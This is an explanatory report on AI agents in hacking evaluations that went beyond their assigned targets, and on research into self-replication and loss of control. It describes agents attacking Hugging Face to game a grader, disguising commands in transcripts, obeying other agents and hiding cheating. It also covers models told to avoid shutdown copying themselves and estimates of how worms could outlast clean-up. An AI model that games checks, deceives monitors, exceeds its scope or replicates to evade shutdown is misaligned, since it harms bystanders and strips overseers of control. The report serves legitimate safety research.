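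## Do agents given attack tasks stay within their assigned targets?

Agents given attack tasks do not reliably stay within their assigned targets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents they had set to attack practice targets had gone after real companies or people. These organisations were measuring how well AI models can hack. Their situation differed from a criminal's because they meant no harm, had switched off some of the safeguards that normally restrain the models, and had often made mistakes in setting up the tests.

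Some of these differences make the tests more informative about attackers. Like the testers, an attacker wants the safeguards off, and is at least as likely to give an agent a badly prepared task. The testers also kept their instructions and the agents' transcripts, so they can investigate whether the agents misunderstood their limits, ignored them or were never told about them.

### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

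OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a target program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the break-in. The agents were explicitly instructed to use only that vulnerability and told that they would fail the task if they got in another way. OpenAI ran them in workspaces meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

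ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into as intended. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%). Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in an internal software store that they all used. On 8 July, one of them left a message there asking for help.

The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model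 that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, then found flaws in the company's own systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

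Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of them attacked a company, hoping to get around this check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented it, so the agents could have scored full marks without the attack by submitting the flags.

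### Did the agents know that Hugging Face was off limits?

In an investigation published in August, METR researchers used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grader, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigation doesn't support the suggestion Fortune (2026) made in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test and might not have considered the work cheating.

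METR therefore concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers, but OpenAI's report describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The two readings overlap because a record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the grading. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

The evidence is clearer that agents understood the limits of their scope. They often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was unintended but did it anyway, and METR saw no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

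A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen credentials. When an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined the attack. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

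METR's investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. These limits are a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but they matter less for whether the agents knew they were out of scope, since several wrote that they were.

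### Agents that took orders from each other

OpenAI gave each agent one task, but many ended up working on other things. Some became coordinators, one of which sent hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances of success. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to end its run early to help the others learn about the grader, but it agreed after they urged it to sacrifice itself.

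METR suggests that the agents may have taken such messages as instructions. If so, an attacker who launches many agents at once could lose control of them to the group, even without a rival attacker. For example, the attacker might assign each agent a different company, but the agents might all target the same one, which nobody chose.

The way OpenAI had trained the model was part of the cause. Its investigators found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training by breaking into parts of the system they were not supposed to touch. This kind of probing became more common during one training run behind the research model. Improvised message boards had appeared in training by May. As with emergent misalignment, the model had tendencies that its instructions did not mention, and an attacker who used such a model would get them too.

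The problem was worse when tasks were difficult and agents had more time. Unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, and agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Attackers often can't tell in advance whether a target is vulnerable, so some of their tasks will also be impossible. Some attackers also give their agents ample opportunity to keep trying, as with the agent that Symantec captured.

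OpenAI was slow to notice, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. After the software store crashed on 4 July, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator control of it. The company made some repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. By then, agents running on a different internal model had used material the earlier agents left behind to regain administrator access to the store.

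OpenAI argues that its commercial products are much safer than the models it was testing. In early experiments after the attack, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with the production harness and its standing instructions, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. Attackers who build their own harness would not have those instructions by default, so the higher rate is probably a better guide to how their agents would behave. They could write similar instructions, but it is unclear how well these would work on an agent whose assigned task is already a crime.

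### Told that none of it was real

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. As in ExploitGym, the models had to find a hidden flag, and the prompt set no limits on where they could look. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left them connected.

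Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked that instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

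Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry for a fictional company to install. It had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because its clock gave the year as 2026. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent back credentials from that system, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems.

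The third model, an internal research version, could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. Later in the run it worked out that its victim was real and unconnected to the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it fairly describes most of what happened, since the models were acting on false information and nobody had told them which systems were off limits. The description fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after the misunderstanding had cleared up. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

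The Mythos 5 case most closely resembles how NotPetya's attackers may have lost control of its spread. Claude did not choose the security company and, according to Anthropic, did not know it existed. Once the package was public, anyone who downloaded it became a victim.

An attacker may also deliberately mislead an agent into believing it is in an exercise, since misleading an agent about its situation is a common way to jailbreak it. An agent that believes this has little reason to spare bystanders. The attacker can't be sure whether an agent that later discovers the truth will stop, as Anthropic's research model did, or carry on, as Opus 4.7 did.

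### A named target and an open internet connection

AISI gave its agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it ran two hacking challenges 122 times in total, using several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes.

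In about 8% of the runs, the agent acted outside its assigned targets. The split between the models, 17 actions to two, is hard to interpret because AISI may have run Mythos 5 far more often, and one run could include several actions.

These agents knew their target. In OpenAI's account of the test, the prompt identified the simulated networks they could attack and named several systems they could not. It did not cover what they were allowed to do on the internet, which AISI lists as a possible cause of the activity. The agents had to infer that permission to attack a practice network didn't extend to other people's systems, which a human tester would hardly need to be told. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected the activity to be so severe.

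An attacker's instructions are likely to resemble AISI's more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The attacker would name the target, assume that the agent can use the internet, and say little about everyone else. Few attackers would think to list all the organisations they don't want to attack.

### The same model in three tests

The July incidents became known because something went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often agents go outside their assigned targets. Three sets of tests measured how often this happens.

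AISI measured cheating in its hacking evaluations, which it defined as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. All the models it tested attempted this at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When AISI questioned them afterwards, they often failed to admit it.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to see whether agents given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their assigned target. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the software company noze, compares the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

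In September, AISI reported on a fully simulated test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. It counted how often agents completed unrequested supply-chain attacks on targets outside their scope. A supply-chain attack reaches victims through software they rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates.

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other model |
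|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Going beyond the assigned target | 48.2% | 0.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| AISI, September 2026 | Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% (GPT-6 Astra) |

GPT-5.6 Sol left its scope nearly eight times as often in one test as in another. GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's test but much worse in AISI's. The security company Socket complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement gave the flattering comparison and left out the independent findings, although OpenAI included them in a longer technical document.

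The results don't necessarily conflict. AISI's September test counted only completed attacks, and Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, so Sol may have tried and failed more often. OpenAI's test reproduces the situation that had just embarrassed the company, which gave Astra's developers a strong reason to fix that fault, so success there might not carry over to a different temptation. The September rates also don't show whether Astra misread its scope or knowingly went beyond it.

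Testing an agent on one kind of target therefore gives an attacker only weak assurance about how it will behave on another. A lapse may also be more serious with a more capable model, because the model is more likely to finish what it starts.

### GTG-1002 and the agent that invented results

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) is the most detailed account of real attackers using agents. It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic found that the group was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm.

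Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The humans chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. They approved the move from scouting a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the choice of data to take. Anthropic's report does not describe Claude attacking an organisation that the group had not selected.

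That is some evidence that attackers can keep an agent on target by approving its main steps. But it's limited, because Anthropic saw the campaign from its own side, did not publish the transcripts, and was not looking for this kind of failure. The models were also older and less capable than those in the July 2026 incidents. Approval also takes time, so it would be much harder with 700 agents than with a few.

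The group did have a different problem, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An agent that invents a password has failed, but the attacker hasn't lost control of it. However, an attacker who approves each step relies on the agent's account of the previous one. If the agent reports that it has broken into the right company when it has broken into another, the attacker may approve the next step against the wrong victim. This worry is more serious with later models, because those that AISI questioned often hid their cheating, and the agents at OpenAI learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another.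 METR found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts, all of it apparently small-scale testing. The agents were trying to fool the grader, not the people in charge.

### Why a criminal case would be hard to recognise

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no well-documented criminal case in which an agent clearly attacked someone against its attacker's wishes. The closest case is the session Unit 42 observed, in which a model changed targets without being asked, but it is unclear whether its attacker minded.

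The lack of cases doesn't show that attackers' agents stay on target. Neither of the two breached organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its own agents might be responsible. OpenAI's instructions and transcripts then showed that nobody had ordered the attack. If the agents had belonged to a criminal who kept quiet, Hugging Face would have found the same damage and stolen credentials, but investigators would probably have assumed that the criminal had chosen the target.

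## Could a malicious agent keep running without its attacker?

A malicious agent could probably keep running for a while after its attacker had gone, but nobody has shown one that could run indefinitely on its own. This would be easiest for a hijacked agent. In the Alder Timber example, the agent kept forwarding invoices after the attacker lost contact with it, because Alder was still paying for the model and the computer. An agent that the attacker launches has nobody to pay its bills, so it must get everything it needs for itself.

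Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues broke those needs into four parts for RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent has to obtain resources such as money or computing power, copy its model's weights out of wherever they are stored, install itself on new machines, and stay on those machines for a long time. The five leading models they tested in 2025 managed many of the individual tasks but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. In a summary covering seven models, the institute reported that they were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites that rent it out, but worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access. It also warned that a model could pass every separate test and still fail to put the parts together.

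### Renting a model or carrying one

If the police arrest an attacker whose agent runs on a commercial model, the agent keeps working until the money runs out or the provider notices the abuse and closes the account. Since the weights are on the provider's servers, closing the account stops every copy of the agent that uses that account.

An agent might earn enough to cover its own costs. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a hypothetical agent whose creator gives it $50 and leaves it to run on its own. It earns $40 by building a web page, spends $30 on calls to the model, and ends up with $60. A malicious agent could make its money through fraud instead. But a provider could still refuse to serve it, even if it could pay.

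An agent on a rented model is easy to copy. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that copy only the small files holding their identity, such as instructions and memories, and not the model's weights. If one provider banned such an agent, it could run from the same files on another provider's model, as long as that model followed the instructions in them.

An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't need an account that a provider could close. Once it has the weights and a machine to run them on, someone has to find and clean that machine to stop it. The agent's disadvantage is the size of the weights it has to copy. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks defenders would almost certainly notice an agent that sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network for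 every new victim.

An attacker who rents a model also keeps an off switch, because they can close the account themselves.

### The agent that looked for more models

The attackers behind the agent that Symantec captured planned to use models that other people were running. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) lists the targets, which include privately run model servers that are open by default and company gateways connected to paid accounts. Using other people's models keeps the attackers anonymous and leaves providers with no attacker account to ban. According to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026), the security firms SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. About half could carry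 out actions as well as produce text.

The operators called the agent's autonomous setting "Skynet" mode. In this mode, its tasks included installing cryptocurrency-mining software on infected machines. The agent also had tools for finding more leaked passwords and unprotected AI services. Symantec's researchers, quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, thought these tools "point to a design meant to sustain itself", since each break-in could supply the computing power for the next.

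An agent like this would last only if it found new models at least as fast as it lost old ones. Owners would cut it off when they noticed a large bill or a slow server, and nobody has measured how long that takes.

All of this describes what the attackers wanted the agent to do. Arab 48's *قراصنة يستهدفون نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي لتحويلها إلى أدوات للهجمات الإلكترونية* (2026) explains that 100,000 steps is a design limit that no one has seen the agent reach. The honeypot ran none of the tools. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека* adds that the researchers have no evidence of the agent's use in large real attacks. TechRadar says the agent installed miners and stole credentials, which goes further than this evidence, though it also notes that Symantec gave no number of victims.

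The attackers do seem to have been trying to use it. A day after the prompt arrived, the honeypot's supposed model received a request from another address to decode a command. The command was a script to install mining software and hide it on servers that handle video from cameras. The honeypot did not run the script either.

Even a working version might not keep running without its attackers, because the hijacked models supply only the reasoning, and the harness has to run somewhere too. If the harness was on one server that the attackers rented, the agent would stop when the server did, however many models it had hijacked. The agent would also stop when it reached its step limit. At ten seconds a step, 100,000 steps would take less than 12 days, after which someone or something would have to start the agent again.

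A real attack of similar length is better documented. In November 2026, the security company Malbear Labs described an agent that had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. Malbear had found over 70 session transcripts in a folder the attacker left open to the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, the operator chose a range of targets, put three machines off limits, and otherwise sent short messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement without being asked.

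The agent did most of the technical work alone, but "Go on" suggests that it sometimes stopped and waited for a person. If the operator had disappeared, it might have kept waiting. The article doesn't say whether the agent avoided the three forbidden machines, which would have been a useful real-world comparison with the Toronto worm.

### Can models copy themselves onto new machines?

Researchers at Fudan University announced in December 2024 that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could make working copies of themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that, over ten trials, the Meta model succeeded 50% of the time and the Alibaba model 90%. In one scenario, the researchers set up the model to detect an approaching shutdown and copy itself first. In another, they told it to make a copy that would make further copies. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses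 Are Coming* (2026) reports that a later Fudan study tested 32 models and that 11 of them copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed".

BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* objects that the models in the 2024 study only did what they were told. That is a good reason not to treat the results as evidence that an AI system would escape on its own initiative. It matters much less for a malicious agent, because the attacker can tell it to copy itself.

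A bigger problem is that copying files is much easier than taking over a stranger's computer. O'Reilly thought a test by Palisade Research in May 2026 was probably the first to show a model exploiting security flaws to copy itself onto a new server. If he is right, the early Fudan results are little evidence of whether an agent could take over new machines. But WIRED describes more recent experiments in which Xudong Pan of Fudan found that models, with a little prompting, would hack into remote computers and copy themselves there to gain resources.

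*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes Palisade's test. Each agent had to find a flaw in a web application, steal credentials, and set up a model on the compromised machine, along with its own harness and prompt. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in between 6% and 19%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. These two commercial models installed Qwen's weights because they couldn't access their own.

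An agent on a rented model could therefore set up an open-weight successor before the provider cut it off, though the successor would be less capable. If Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.6-27B, for example, the success rate would fall from four in five to one in three.

The commercial models are improving quickly. Anthropic's went from 6% to 81% within 12 months, according to an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. But Palisade had planted the flaws, and O'Reilly compares many such test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the results to look far less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring.

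Small models are still weak at self-replication. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could write a self-replicating "genome", which had to produce a copy that could itself make a working copy. Five leading commercial models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 mostly smaller models that the researchers ran on their own machines succeeded.

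### Fifteen television boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether an agent could run on cheap household devices instead of in a data centre. To spread, a model has to find a device, gain the right to run code on it, transfer the weights and harness, get the copy running, and repeat the process from there. The researchers tested parts of this sequence separately.

In one test, 15 unbranded Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, jointly ran the open-weight model Gemma4-26B-A4B. The model was too big for any single box, so each held a piece of it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives their combined speed as 0.39 tokens per second, or one word fragment about every two and a half seconds. In a separate test, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B set up a running model on eight of nine kinds of hardware,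 which ranged from hobbyist boards to data-centre processors.

Only one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the full cycle. It was tested on a simplified network of eight simulated Android devices, each with a debugging port that let anyone in without a password. It spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other.

But even in Anthropic's most complete demonstration, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It has 744 billion parameters, far too many for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. None of the other open-weight models could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed them, so switching off its server would presumably have stopped the spread.

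The unprotected port is somewhat realistic. Some of the cheap boxes taken over by Kimwolf, a real botnet (a network of hijacked devices under an attacker's control), had left the factory with the same port open, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. But Anthropic stressed that it had not shown an autonomous system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

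Kimwolf infected more than two million devices at its peak. Anthropic estimates that a network of that size, at 15 boxes per copy, could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B and produce about 52,000 tokens a second in total. By its estimate, this is equivalent to roughly 40 H100s, a type of graphics processor common in AI data centres. That is very little computing power for two million devices, but an agent would not need much to keep running.

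It would also be slow. Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the television boxes, setting up a model on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at the fastest of these speeds would take about 6,300 years of agents' work. The copies would work at the same time, so the threat is less remote than that total makes it sound. If the number of infected devices doubled every 28 hours, one device would become two million in about 25 days (21 doublings). If it doubled every 150 hours, this would take a little over four months. Real growth would be slower in both cases, because some attempts would fail and owners would clean some devices.

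The main obstacle is that models small enough to run on cheap devices aren't capable of completing the cycle. Anthropic projects that a model with about 30 billion parameters could be good enough by the end of 2026. The projection extrapolates from models' past improvement on a general index of ability, so it is only a rough guide to when one could complete the cycle. Better models also wouldn't make the slow hardware any faster.

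### Surviving a clean-up

Before any of these demonstrations, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examined agents that multiply outside human control. METR had introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for this ability a year earlier. According to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of rogue agents, but it gave a low priority to setting a specific test threshold for this threat. It preferred to measure more general abilities that an agent would need in order to replicate, such as autonomy and adaptation.

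Anthropic took a similar view of shutdown two years later. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the company saying that such a replicator would be hard to stop because "there's no centralized point to shut off". A network whose copies can all replicate by themselves has no such point, but defenders can still end the outbreak by removing copies one at a time, as long as this keeps the reproduction number below one.

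Perhaps the most important result in Anthropic's study affects this number. When each generation of Qwen3.5-9B passed notes to the next, its success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, depending on the test. Nobody retrained the model; later copies did better because they had a record of what earlier ones had tried.

To see how much that could matter, suppose that every attempt takes 28 hours, whether or not it succeeds, and that owners and internet providers remove the average copy after 48 hours. Each copy then has time for about 1.7 attempts. Multiplying this by the success rate gives the reproduction number:

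| Success rate | New copies per copy |
|---|---|
| 45% (no notes) | 0.77 |
| 61% (lowest result with notes) | 1.05 |
| 84% (highest result with notes) | 1.44 |

The same clean-up would wipe out only the copies without notes. This is just an illustration, because the 48 hours is invented and setting up the model is only one step in the cycle. But it shows why an outbreak that defenders were containing could start growing again without anyone releasing a new version.

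Slow copies would give defenders some advantages. Moving several gigabytes of weights onto a television box creates noticeable network traffic, and devices that each run part of a model have to communicate constantly. *adaptive agentic worms are here* suggests that a worm could partly hide by working at off-peak hours and using less of each machine, but it would then spread even more slowly.

The notes are also a problem for an attacker, because later copies act on instructions that the attacker didn't write and may never see. An attacker who returned after 20 generations might find the agents still running but no longer working as planned.

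### Copies that drop the payload

Copies of the worm might lose the payload, the harmful task that the attacker wanted done, such as mining cryptocurrency or stealing files. A copy can often spread without the payload. If mining slows a television box until the owner unplugs it, a copy that has lost the mining software may last longer and infect more devices. Over many generations, such copies could outnumber the ones that still do what the attacker wanted.

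*adaptive agentic worms are here* points out that a worm which altered its own copies would have everything natural selection requires: replication, variation between copies, and differences in how well they spread. In *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, a commentary on Anthropic's study, the theoretical biologist Alex Washburne cites a related rule from ecology that when species compete for one scarce resource, the winner is the one that can reproduce on the least of it. He applies the rule to competition between AI products, but it would also favour a worm that didn't spend scarce computing power on a payload.

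An invented example shows how fast this could happen. Start with 100 copies, of which 99 carry the payload and one has lost it. Each copy with the payload makes an average of 1.5 new copies per generation, and each copy without it makes 1.8. Counting only the newest generation, the share without the payload after n generations is

1.8ⁿ / (1.8ⁿ + 99 × 1.5ⁿ)

The ratio of copies without the payload to copies with it grows by 1.8/1.5, or 20%, each time.

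| Generation | Share without the payload |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 7 | 3.5% |
| 25 | 49% |
| 50 | 99% |

The change is hard to see at first. The longest chain in the Toronto experiments was seven generations, and 3.5% of that 33-machine network is about one machine, so an experiment of that size could easily miss the effect.

The example also assumes a large supply of vulnerable machines. The 25th generation alone would contain about 4.9 million copies, more than twice the number of devices in Kimwolf. In practice the worm might run out of vulnerable machines well before then, and infecting new ones quickly would no longer help much. A payload that made owners notice the infection could still be a disadvantage, because unnoticed copies would stay on their machines.

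Another assumption is that a copy spreads faster without its payload, but some payloads help it spread. The Symantec agent was supposed to steal credentials, which would also give it access to more models, so a copy that stopped stealing them would probably die out. Mining looks easier to lose, since the published descriptions don't suggest that the agent could spend the proceeds on itself. Selection might therefore leave an attacker with a worm that still broke into computers and stole passwords but no longer made money.

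The loss also has to be heritable, meaning that a copy without the payload makes more copies without it. AgentWorm's asymptomatic carriers don't qualify, because they ignored the harmful task but could still pass on a prompt containing it, which the next agent might obey. The Toronto worm comes closer, because some copies changed the code of the copies they made. Later generations could inherit such a change, but the researchers don't report tracking whether any did.

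No published experiment appears to have shown an AI-driven worm losing its payload through selection. *adaptive agentic worms are here* says its author was not sure that anyone was working on self-altering worms. Simpler replicators have lost parts they didn't need through selection. In 1967, Sol Spiegelman's group used an enzyme to copy a virus's genetic material in test tubes, where the virus no longer had to infect anything. After 74 rounds, the surviving strands had lost 83% of their length and were copied much faster. In Tierra, a computer simulation that Thomas Ray built around 1990, small programs copied themselves with random errors, and shorter versions soon appeared that spread by using their neighbours' copying code.

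A worm that runs on a language model might deliberately delete a payload that uses a lot of resources, much as the Toronto copies edited their own limits, so the loss would not depend on random errors. Many copies might do this independently. But a model whose instructions described the payload as part of its goal would have less reason to remove it.

Researchers could test this in a sealed network by giving a worm a harmless payload that wastes processor time and counting how many copies in each generation still run the payload. Seven generations would be too few unless the payload used a lot of processor time. A reply to *adaptive agentic worms are here* proposes a safer version, in which agents evolve their harnesses inside a game and never attack real software.

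## When does misuse become loss of control?

A worm that has outlived its attacker and dropped its payload is hard to classify. It is misuse because a person released it for a harmful purpose, but it also sounds like loss of control because nobody directs it any longer. Published definitions of loss of control disagree about such cases, mainly because they differ on whose control matters and on whether it must be impossible for people to regain it.

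### Whose control counts?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". "Anyone" includes criminals, so the definition doesn't apply while an attacker can still steer a hijacked agent, however badly the victims fare. A case that starts with a criminal can still meet the definition. According to the report, a system might undermine human control because someone designed or instructed it to, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI.

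The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines loss of control more loosely. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Its definition covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss need not be irreversible under this definition.

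The code doesn't specify which humans. It most likely refers to developers, since the code is for them, but "humans" could also include an attacker. The word "or" is ambiguous too. Saying that someone has lost the ability to read, write or speak normally means they have lost all three. On that reading, an agent that ignores directions but still has a working off switch would not count as a loss of control.

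Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, start from the operator. In their definition, an AI system strays so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can't "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted results. They wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, along with a scale of warning levels:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
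| 0 | Normal operation, with no warning signs |
| 1 | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across real incidents, or two or more signs in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs at scale |

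The seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without authorisation, competently pursuing the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Most of the levels describe how widespread these behaviours have become, so they are better suited to tracking the whole field than to classifying one agent.

Scales for loss of control are hard to apply consistently. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) places that summer's test incidents at Level 2. Its scale allows Level 3 when one system shows two signs, yet the report found three together in the most serious case at the UK's AI Security Institute.

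Other documents take the point of view of the company that built the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists losses that AI developers and their executives would find unacceptable, including lost revenue, reputational damage and loss of control over the company's own codebase. US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that covers both designers and operators. As Stix and colleagues quote it, a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that goes against their instructions, exceeds the scope they intended, or "alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization". A system can meet this description even if someone could still stop it.

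Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups the ways AI can cause harm by which precautions would help, and it has no separate category for loss of control. In misuse, the adversary is a person using the system, and in misalignment it is the system itself. Mistakes have no adversary, and structural risks come from the interaction of many people and systems. The paper uses the developer's intentions as its standard, so an agent that faithfully serves a criminal falls under misuse, and the criminal's intentions matter only as part of the cause of the harm.

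Much of this disagreement goes away if we specify whose control we mean. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. In the Alder Timber example, the attacker gains control by hijacking the email agent, and Alder loses it.

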